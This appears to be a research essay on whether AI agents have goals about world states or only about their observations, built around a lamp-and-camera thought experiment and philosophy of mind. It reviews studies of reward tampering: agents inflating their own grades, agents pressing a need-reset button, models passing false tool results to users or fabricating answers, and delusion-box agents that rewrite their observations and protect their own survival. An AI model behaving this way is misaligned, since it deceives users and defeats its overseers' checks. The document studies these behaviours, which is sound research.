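Stating the goal can greatly increase a model's hidden reward. In a boat-racing task, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised it from −9.06 to 21.96. Çağatan and Zhao ran this comparison only for the boat race, and their reinforcement learning experiments also left out the tomato task. Telling a model to keep the tomatoes watered and explaining what the bucket does would be a much better test of its goal.

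### Agents that set their own score

Africa and Ting (2025) prove for a simple case, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, that tampering can be the best policy when the reward depends on observations. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering is always possible and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most r on average, where r is below 1. Tampering now is then better than working now by at least 1 − r, regardless of how much weight future rewards get. The photograph over the lens is one example of such tampering.

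Africa and Ting tested this with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In two conditions, the model graded each of its own answers. In one, that grade was the training reward, and in the other, an outside score set the reward and the grade had no effect. When the larger model was trained to write summaries with its own grades as the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In a third condition, with outside scoring and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but also by about 0.55 when it had no effect, so the models were overconfident even without that incentive.

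A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself gets no feedback on the quality of its work, so its low accuracy isn't evidence that it came to want high grades at the expense of good summaries. Training could have left it with only a habit of writing high numbers. The smaller model kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so the habit doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

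Frequent tampering can also come from a failure to learn. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent had three artificial needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. It earned extra reward whenever its total need D fell:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Here h is the vector of needs. Over an episode, these terms add up to the starting need minus the final need, so their sum can't exceed the starting need of 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero.

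The best policy presses the button once or twice and still finishes the task. On every layout that Metoyer checked, such a plan was worth at least 1.462, while any plan that left the task undone was worth at most 0.75. Yet agents with the button solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, they solved it in every run. Without the penalty, their choices were still close to random, and an agent that picks at random among seven actions presses the button about once every seven steps. An observer could mistake this for caring about their needs and not about the goal, so an experiment on goals has to show first that the agent has learned to pursue something.

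### Tools that report false states

A language model agent gets much of its information about the world from tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, so a false result from a tool is like a false image from a faulty camera.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave models a tool for questions they answered correctly without help, and changed only the part of the tool's output that mattered for the answer. None of the 14 models consistently resisted the false results across all three tools. Agents often made more tool calls when the output was false, especially with the code-running tool, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a problem. Sometimes an agent questioned the result and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

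In those cases, the model resembles an agent that correctly represents the lamp as out and still acts on the "lit" frame. But the model may instead have inferred that the user wanted the tool's result, or given the tool more weight than its own memory. Giving an answer also differs from acting to bring about a state of the world.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tool outputs that could not answer the question. When the tool reported an error, the models never responded dishonestly. When it reported "ok" but returned an empty, outdated or otherwise unusable value, up to 45.3% of responses asserted something that the output did not support or gave a made-up reason for declining. After comparing different instructions, Sethi and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the lack of a named failure state, meaning that nothing told the models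 what to report when a tool failed. This suggests that the missing instruction explains more of the problem than any tendency to follow the status message and ignore the facts behind it.

The measurements in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) come closer to what is needed to test for goals. The study introduces four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value that looks normal. It records separately whether the agent noticed the fault and whether the environment ended in the state the same model reaches without the fault. If an agent notices that a "done" message is false and the environment still ends in the wrong state, the agent may be satisfied with the message, or it may not know how to repair the damage.

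As with the photograph, an agent that doesn't know its sensor is wrong reveals nothing about its goal. A trial counts as evidence only if the agent notices the fault and could do something about it.

### Separating the lamp from the camera

A decisive experiment would separately control the lamp, the camera's frames and the agent's beliefs about each. Suppose the agent has one decision left, after which the episode ends with a final frame. Pressing the igniter subtracts 0.2 points and lights an unlit lamp with probability 0.8, while a lit lamp stays lit. The camera and the photograph work as before. One agent gets a point if the lamp is lit at the end, and the other if the final frame is "lit".

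The table shows what each agent should do, with its expected score in brackets. In the patched cases, researchers edit only the agent's beliefs.

| Situation | Goal: a lit lamp | Goal: a "lit" frame | Tested in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that the lamp is lit and the lens is clear | Wait (1) | Wait (0.9) | Starting point for comparison |
| The lamp goes out, but all observations stay the same | Wait (1) | Wait (0.9) | No |
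| The agent sees the lamp go out, then sees the photograph cover the lens | Press (0.6) | Wait (1) | Partly: tomatoes, with almost no memory |
| The lamp stays lit, but the agent sees a picture of an unlit lamp cover the lens and can remove it for 0.2 | Leave it (1) | Remove it (0.7) | Partly: false tool results, without telling the agent |
| Patch: lamp out, lens clear | Press (0.6) | Press (0.54) | Partly: the grid study, with no separate sensor |
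| Patch: lamp lit, lens covered by the photograph | Wait (1) | Wait (1) | No |
| Patch: lamp out, lens covered by the photograph | Press (0.6) | Wait (1) | No |

If the lamp goes out without leaving a trace in the observations, no agent can respond, whatever its goal. This case is still a useful control, because an agent that responds must have a source of information that the researchers overlooked. To change the world in a way the agent can act on, researchers have to keep the current frame the same and vary the earlier ones.

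The picture of the unlit lamp works as a test only because the agent makes no decisions afterward. If more decisions followed, an agent that wants a lit lamp might also give something up to remove the picture, so that it could see when the lamp needed attention.

The last row matters most because the two agents act differently despite having the same history. Patching only the belief about the lamp leads both to press the igniter. Patching only the belief about the lens leaves both waiting, but the expected score of the agent that wants "lit" frames should rise from 0.9 to 1, while the other agent's should stay at 1. Researchers could also check these scores if they can read the agents' value estimates.

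Different goals about histories can predict different behavior. If the agent gets a point for a final "lit" frame unless the record shows that it covered the lens itself, it should act like the agent with the frame goal in all three patched cases, because the record never shows it covering the lens. If it instead scores its history by computing the probability that the lamp is lit, and the patch changes that probability, it will act like the agent with the lamp goal. In that case, "it wants a lit lamp" and "it wants a history that makes a lit lamp probable" describe the same computation.

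The patches also need checking, because edits to predictors have sometimes disturbed a second belief or faded in later layers. The agent's prediction of the next frame can serve as a check because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If a patch makes the agent believe that the lamp is out and the lens is clear, the agent should give a "lit" frame a probability of 0.1 if it waits. If the patch instead makes the agent believe that the lamp is out and the photograph covers the lens, that probability should be 1. A patch that changes the agent's choice without changing its prediction to match the intended belief has probably altered the decision directly.

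Starting with agents whose goals researchers have good reason to expect would also help. Researchers could train one agent on the real state of the lamp and another on the frames, with many episodes in which something covers the lens. If the experiment could not distinguish these two agents, its result for a third would be little evidence of that agent's goal.

The third agent might have trained only with a clear lens. It would then never have needed to distinguish the lamp from the camera's picture of it, so it might have no separate belief about the lens for researchers to patch.

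## What goals an agent can have if it does not represent hidden state

Suppose researchers probe the lamp agent's memory and find nothing about the lamp beyond what the latest frame shows. They might conclude that the agent wants only "lit" frames, since it seems to have no way of wanting anything else. This reasoning has four premises:

1. An agent can have a goal about something only if it represents that thing as distinct from its appearance.
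2. This agent does not represent hidden state.
3. The agent has some goal.
4. Its goal can only be about hidden states or about observations.

If all four premises are true, the agent's goal must be observation-level. Philosophers have argued for decades about claims like premise 1, because these claims depend on what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

### Goals that come from a history of selection

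The simplest theory, that an internal state is about whatever causes it, cannot account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so the theory implies that the state is about cats or crumpled paper and that the person has made no mistake. The theory also implies that a photograph over the lens could never mislead the lamp agent, because any state the photograph caused would be partly about photographs.

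Teleological theories allow for mistakes by appealing to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if a particular heart fails to, because pumping is the reason natural selection preserved hearts. Ruth Millikan's theory applies the same idea to a frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. On her theory, the frog's visual state represents food because snapping helped its ancestors only when there was food in front of them. This is true even though the frog can't tell food from other small, dark, moving things.

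David Papineau's version applies directly to goals. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the changes to a network that raise reward. Several of these philosophers allow learning to create functions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have not agreed on which kinds of selection count. If training does count, a lamp agent with no memory that presses the igniter after every "dark" frame can have a goal about the lamp. It has that goal if engineers computed its reward from the real lamp, because training then favoured pressing because it lit the lamp. Premise 1 would then be false, because this agent represents nothing apart from the current frame.

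It's less clear what the theory implies if the engineers computed the reward from the frames. Pressing produced "lit" frames by lighting the lamp, so both effects helped to earn the reward. The same difficulty arises for biological functions. A gene might change an antelope's haemoglobin and so increase its oxygen uptake, which lets it climb to richer pasture and improves its chances of survival. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Karen Neander avoids the problem for the frog by asking what its visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes have never responded to nutritional value, so on her theory the frog represents something small, dark and moving. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution to the problem is convincing.

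Even a theory that settled what an agent's states represent might not predict what the agent will do. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state the kimu enter when they see red represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it.

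Similarly, under Papineau's theory, the lamp agent without a memory has a goal about the lamp if its reward came from the lamp. But once a photograph covers the lens, the agent will leave an unlit lamp alone. Its goal in this sense reflects how the engineers trained it, which they already knew, and doesn't predict how it will behave in situations that training left out.

### Goals that come from links to the world

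On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, whatever its history. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we already know it will stay put without supposing that it wants to.

A simple thermostat barely qualifies as having a goal about the temperature of a room. We can say that it wants a warmer room and believes the boiler is off, but nothing inside it is specific to heat. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding a camera that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check for draughts. With each addition, the mechanism would work in fewer other settings, until for practical purposes its states can only be about the temperature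 of this room.

By this standard, a lamp agent with one input and one button has only a loose connection to lamps, since it could equally run a pump with a gauge that reads "full" or "empty". Dennett doesn't require a representation to come first, so he would reject premise 1 as it stands. But an agent with many links to the lamp needs a lot of internal organisation to use them, so it would probably satisfy the premise anyway. An agent with no trace of hidden state is more like the simple thermostat, and neither "it wants a lit lamp" nor "it wants 'lit' frames" describes it very well.

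Virgo and colleagues, who build on Dennett's approach, attribute beliefs even more readily. Their theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs about the environment even to a regulator that only keeps itself in good condition, as an animal does when it maintains its body temperature. Premise 2 would then be false of almost any agent that succeeds at anything. But such beliefs may be trivial, so the agent might still have no useful information about the lamp.

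### Constancy and multiple cues

Tyler Burge defends a stricter standard of representation in *Origins of Objectivity*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He holds that perceiving a thing, unlike merely registering a stimulus, requires perceptual constancy, the ability to represent something as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. For example, we see an object as keeping its size as it moves away, although its image on the retina shrinks. We can state conditions under which a thermostat's internal state is accurate, but Burge considers them trivial because they don't help explain how the thermostat works.

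Burge also rejects attempts to reduce accuracy to biological usefulness. An animal might benefit from detecting predators too readily if the false alarms made it stronger and more agile, but those alarms would still be errors. Similarly, if pressing the igniter carries no penalty, training might favour an agent that treats the lamp as out on the slightest evidence. Its internal state would then often be wrong, even though it was doing what training had selected it to do.

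Burge's view supports only part of premise 1, however. Constancy comes from automatic processes, and Burge argues that a perceiver doesn't need to understand the difference between appearance and reality. Requiring that understanding would imply that infants and animals can't perceive objects. By this standard, the lamp agent could represent the lamp if one of its internal states stayed the same while the lamp's image became brighter, smaller or partly blocked. It would not need to represent the camera separately. A photograph might still fool the agent, as illusions fool people, but that would not show that its goal was about images.

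Kim Sterelny's account of how belief evolved emphasises combining several cues. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains that Sterelny begins with systems that link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for instance, runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. Such systems need few resources but are easy to exploit. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by copying the flashes of potential mates. Sterelny uses the term "robust tracking" for combining several cues, as reed warblers do when they recognise cuckoo eggs in their nests by size, colour, shape, when the egg appeared and whether a cuckoo has been nearby.

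Suppose the lamp agent gains a heat sensor and a meter that measures light on the far wall. Each is right 80% of the time, and all the sensors make independent mistakes. If the agent starts with even odds that the lamp is lit, a "dark" frame divides those odds by nine, while a warm reading and a bright wall each multiply them by four. The odds become 16 to 9, a belief of 0.64 that the lamp is lit, so the agent can reasonably leave the lamp alone even though the camera shows it dark.

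A sceptic could still say that the agent's goal is some combination of sensor readings. Fred Dretske faced this problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to oxygen-free mud where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. It's unclear whether the magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen-free mud is or correctly represent the local magnetic field. Adding another sensor doesn't solve this, because the bacteria might then represent "this field or that light level".

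Dretske answered that a creature must be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of signals could replace that thing. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, so its list of signals is still finite. The objection applies even more easily to a network whose weights stop changing after training, unless the network can still learn to use a new sensor through its memory.

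Given these disagreements, premise 1 is doubtful as a claim about all goals. The premise is much more plausible for a goal that would keep the agent working on the lamp while the camera image is misleading, because the agent would need some information about the lamp besides the current frame.

### When a probe finds nothing

The evidence for premise 2 is usually a failed probe, but the probe may have failed only because researchers looked for the wrong format or in the wrong place. The two-unit networks may have stored their beliefs in a form that a linear probe could not read, and the blind navigators trained in a single house could have stored that house's layout in their weights.

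A linear probe can fail completely even when a network's memory determines the hidden state. Suppose two units of the memory each take the value 1 or −1. They have the same value when the lamp is lit and opposite values when it is out, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither unit is correlated with the lamp, so the best linear fit has an R² of zero. But multiplying the two values gives the lamp's state exactly, and a later layer of the network could easily do that.

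An agent can also store information outside its network. In a T-maze with a wide corridor, it could walk along the upper wall if the first observation showed that the treasure was up, and along the lower wall otherwise. At the junction, it could tell which way to turn by observing its position, so its network would not need to remember the cue.

For these reasons, premise 2 needs more support than one failed probe. Researchers could try several kinds of probe and check that each one works on a network known to contain the information. They could also give the agent different histories that end with the same observation. If its choices never depend on which history it was given, even when the lamp's state matters, then any information it has about the lamp doesn't affect those choices.

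### Reflexes without goals

The cockroach's escape response also casts doubt on premise 3. One internal state both registers the gust and triggers running, and nothing in this mechanism represents safety as something to achieve. A lamp agent that presses the igniter after a "dark" frame and waits after a "lit" one may work the same way, in which case it has no goal about either the lamp or the frames. A reflex doesn't become a goal by succeeding reliably, since an agent can achieve a result without knowing that it has.

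*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that it is useful to speak of goals when doing so groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated, such as all the things an animal does because it thinks they will get it food. Engineers could look for such a grouping by jamming the igniter. If the agent then fetches a match, or refills an empty lamp with oil, "it wants the lamp lit" groups these behaviours in a way that "it presses after dark frames" does not. But "it wants 'lit' frames" would group them equally well.

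Sterelny sets a higher standard for desires than for beliefs. He argues that drives such as thirst, if ranked in a fixed order of priority, can control much of an animal's behaviour without the animal representing any outcome it wants. Preferences, in his sense, are representations of goal states that an agent can use to plan, and he thinks even humans rely on them only partly. Beliefs evolved because the outside world is often misleading, whereas the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so simple internal signals are usually enough.

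Spurrett disagrees with Sterelny, arguing that there is a limit to how clear signals inside the body can be, and that an animal that tracks the outside world well could also gain from tracking how valuable different outcomes are. If Sterelny is right, an agent could represent the lamp accurately and still have only a set of drives. On Spurrett's view, we should expect selection that produces good representations of the world to favour representations of value as well.

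### What a thermostat controls

Premise 4 leaves out goals about the agent's own actions, internal states or beliefs. Xu and Hubinger's thermostat shows how hard it can be to rule these out. It responds only to the tiny region around its sensor, so we might say that its goal is a certain reading rather than a certain room temperature. But each reading puts it in exactly one internal state, so it is equally simple to say that its goal is to be in the corresponding state. Its goal could even be about actions, such as turning the heat up when the reading is low and down when it is high.

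A lamp agent without memory has the same ambiguity. A given frame always puts it in the same internal state, so any evidence that it wants "lit" frames is equally good evidence that it wants the internal state those frames cause. If the agent has memory, the same frame can occur with different internal states, and researchers can begin to tell the two goals apart. The conclusion of the argument from a failed probe is therefore hardest to establish when the agent has no memory, which is also when premise 2 is most secure.

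William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, held that all behaviour is the control of perception. An organism compares what it perceives with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. For example, a driver in a crosswind keeps adjusting the steering wheel so that the view of the road stays almost the same. To find out what a system controls, one can disturb a variable and see whether the system cancels the disturbance. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and someone opens a window, the heating comes on and restores the temperature of both the room and the sensor. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the room.

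Powers's view is compatible with much of what people mean by a goal about the world. Taken literally, it makes every goal, including every human one, a goal about perceptions, whether a probe succeeds or fails. But Powers used "perception" broadly, to include signals that a nervous system builds from many inputs. If the lamp agent combines its frames with heat readings and a memory of having taped the lens, the resulting signal is in effect its belief about the lamp. An agent that controls this signal will not be satisfied by a photograph it remembers putting there.

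### An argument that proves too much

An agent that wants "lit" frames usually wants future frames to be "lit", and it cannot observe those yet. If premise 1 applies to lamps, it should also apply to future frames, so a goal about future frames would require a representation of them. But as Nayebi's bets on frames showed, histories that end with the same frame can lead to very different futures, and an agent that retains only the last frame has to treat those histories alike. So if the argument shows that this agent cannot have a goal about the lamp, it also shows that the agent cannot have a goal that depends on telling these futures apart.

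A defender might answer that the agent doesn't have to represent future frames, because training has already given a high value to pressing after a "dark" frame. But training on the real lamp could produce the same rule. The defender then has to explain why a goal about the lamp requires representing the lamp, if a goal about frames doesn't require representing future frames.

Alternatively, an agent could represent the chance of a "lit" frame without representing the lamp. This makes little difference while the lens is clear and the lamp is steady. Under those conditions, that chance and the belief that the lamp is lit determine each other, so a probe that can read one should be able to read the other.

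The argument that the agent's goal is about its camera frames is strongest once the photograph covers the lens, because the frames then no longer depend on the lamp. Researchers would have to show that the agent predicts its own frames, uses those predictions to choose actions, and has lost track of the lamp. This would be positive evidence of a goal about frames, which a failed probe for the lamp can't provide on its own.

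### Why a world model is not enough

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives reasons to reject the rule that an agent has a goal about the world whenever it has a good model of the world. The paper's idealised agents consider every computable environment that fits their history, which requires more computation than any real machine could do. Each agent can also use the delusion box to rewrite its observations. The agents differ in what they maximise.

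| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on observations, as soon as possible | Writes the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
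| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because the box blocks new information |

The first three agents use the box because of what they have learned about the world. Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box's existence, and let r be its average reward per step without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once

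P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.9 per step, as it does for a lamp agent that keeps its lamp lit, the agent will use the box by the time P reaches about 0.91. If honest work earns only 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P reaches 0.67. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If it can reach its goal in three steps with the box and five without, a probability of just over one quarter is enough for it to use the box.

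Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent can now lose its supply of maximum rewards, so it has to protect itself. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Such an agent needs accurate information about threats in the outside world, so it could represent a great deal of hidden state just to keep receiving an observation that it produces itself.

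Hibbard proposed keeping the learned model and changing what the agent values. In one example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it scores a point at each step if its action matches r. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent can use a delusion box to replace its observations of s and v.

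An agent that has learned these rules can always match r by remembering the last value of s. If it uses the box for one step, it misses that value and has to calculate it from earlier ones, which gives the right answer 99% of the time. The longer it uses the box, the less certain it becomes, and after 100 steps it would match r only about 66% of the time. The agent gains nothing from the box, so it leaves the box off.

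This result depends on the agent's need for information. Hibbard points out that if the world followed its rules with certainty, an agent that had learned them would no longer need to observe it, and its utility function would give no extra value to further observations. An agent that uses the box might therefore still have a goal about the world if it already knows all it needs to.

An agent can also have a goal about the world while its model of the world is inaccurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while trying to dry their hair. Despite the mistake, the person's goal was still to have dry hair.

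An agent can avoid tampering with its sensors without having a goal about what they measure. Arbital describes a training method in which an extra signal marks fake ways of getting reward. The designers later switch the signal off and hope the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. Yudkowsky worries that it may only have learned not to interfere with the reward itself. If a visitor taped the photograph over the lens, a lamp agent trained this way might do nothing. Yudkowsky has more hope for an agent that has learned to pursue a particular hidden cause of its sense data, in this case the lamp.

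### How much a probe should change the odds

A failed probe can still be evidence about an agent's goal, even if it doesn't prove anything. Suppose we start with even odds between a world-state goal and an observation-level goal. Suppose also that a probe for the lamp would succeed with probability 0.95 if the agent has the world-state goal and 0.6 if it has the observation-level goal. These numbers are invented for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the world-state goal after a success is

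0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 0.61

and after a failure it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 0.11

Failing to find information about the lamp changes the odds much more than finding it does. A failure is very unlikely under the world-state goal and eight times as likely under the observation-level goal, while a success is only about 1.6 times as likely under the world-state goal. An agent that wants "lit" frames often has a use for information about the lamp, so a success is fairly likely under either goal. Failures are also rarer, at 22.5% of cases overall, which balances their larger effect, so the probability averaged over both results stays at one half, as it must.

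The size of each change depends on what we assume about agents and probes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. For simplicity, we assume that the probe makes no mistakes and that the 0.95 and 0.6 in the first row are the shares of agents that have a representation.

| Assumption | World-state goal after success | World-state goal after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.61 | 0.11 |
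| The probe misses 30% of representations | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| The probe succeeds half the time when there is no representation | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Only 70% of agents with the world-state goal have a representation | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Only 20% of agents with the observation-level goal have a representation | 0.83 | 0.06 |

If a probe misses representations, we learn less from its failures but no less from its successes. The reverse is true if the probe can work out the answer by itself. The fourth row allows for theories like Papineau's, on which an agent can have a goal about the lamp without representing the lamp separately. If such agents are common, we learn little about the goal from a failed probe.

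The last row shows that researchers could make a successful probe more informative by running it in situations where an agent that wants "lit" frames has no use for information about the lamp, such as after the photograph covers the lens. Repeating a similar probe on the same network would help much less. Two independent failures would reduce the probability to about 0.015, but if two linear probes both failed, it would probably be for the same reason.

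The calculation also assumes that the agent has one of these two goals. Suppose it might instead have only reflexes, in which case the probe would succeed with probability 0.3, and suppose each of the three options starts with a probability of one third. After the probe fails, the probability is about 0.04 for a world-state goal and 0.61 for only reflexes. The probability of an observation-level goal is 0.35, hardly more than the initial one third.
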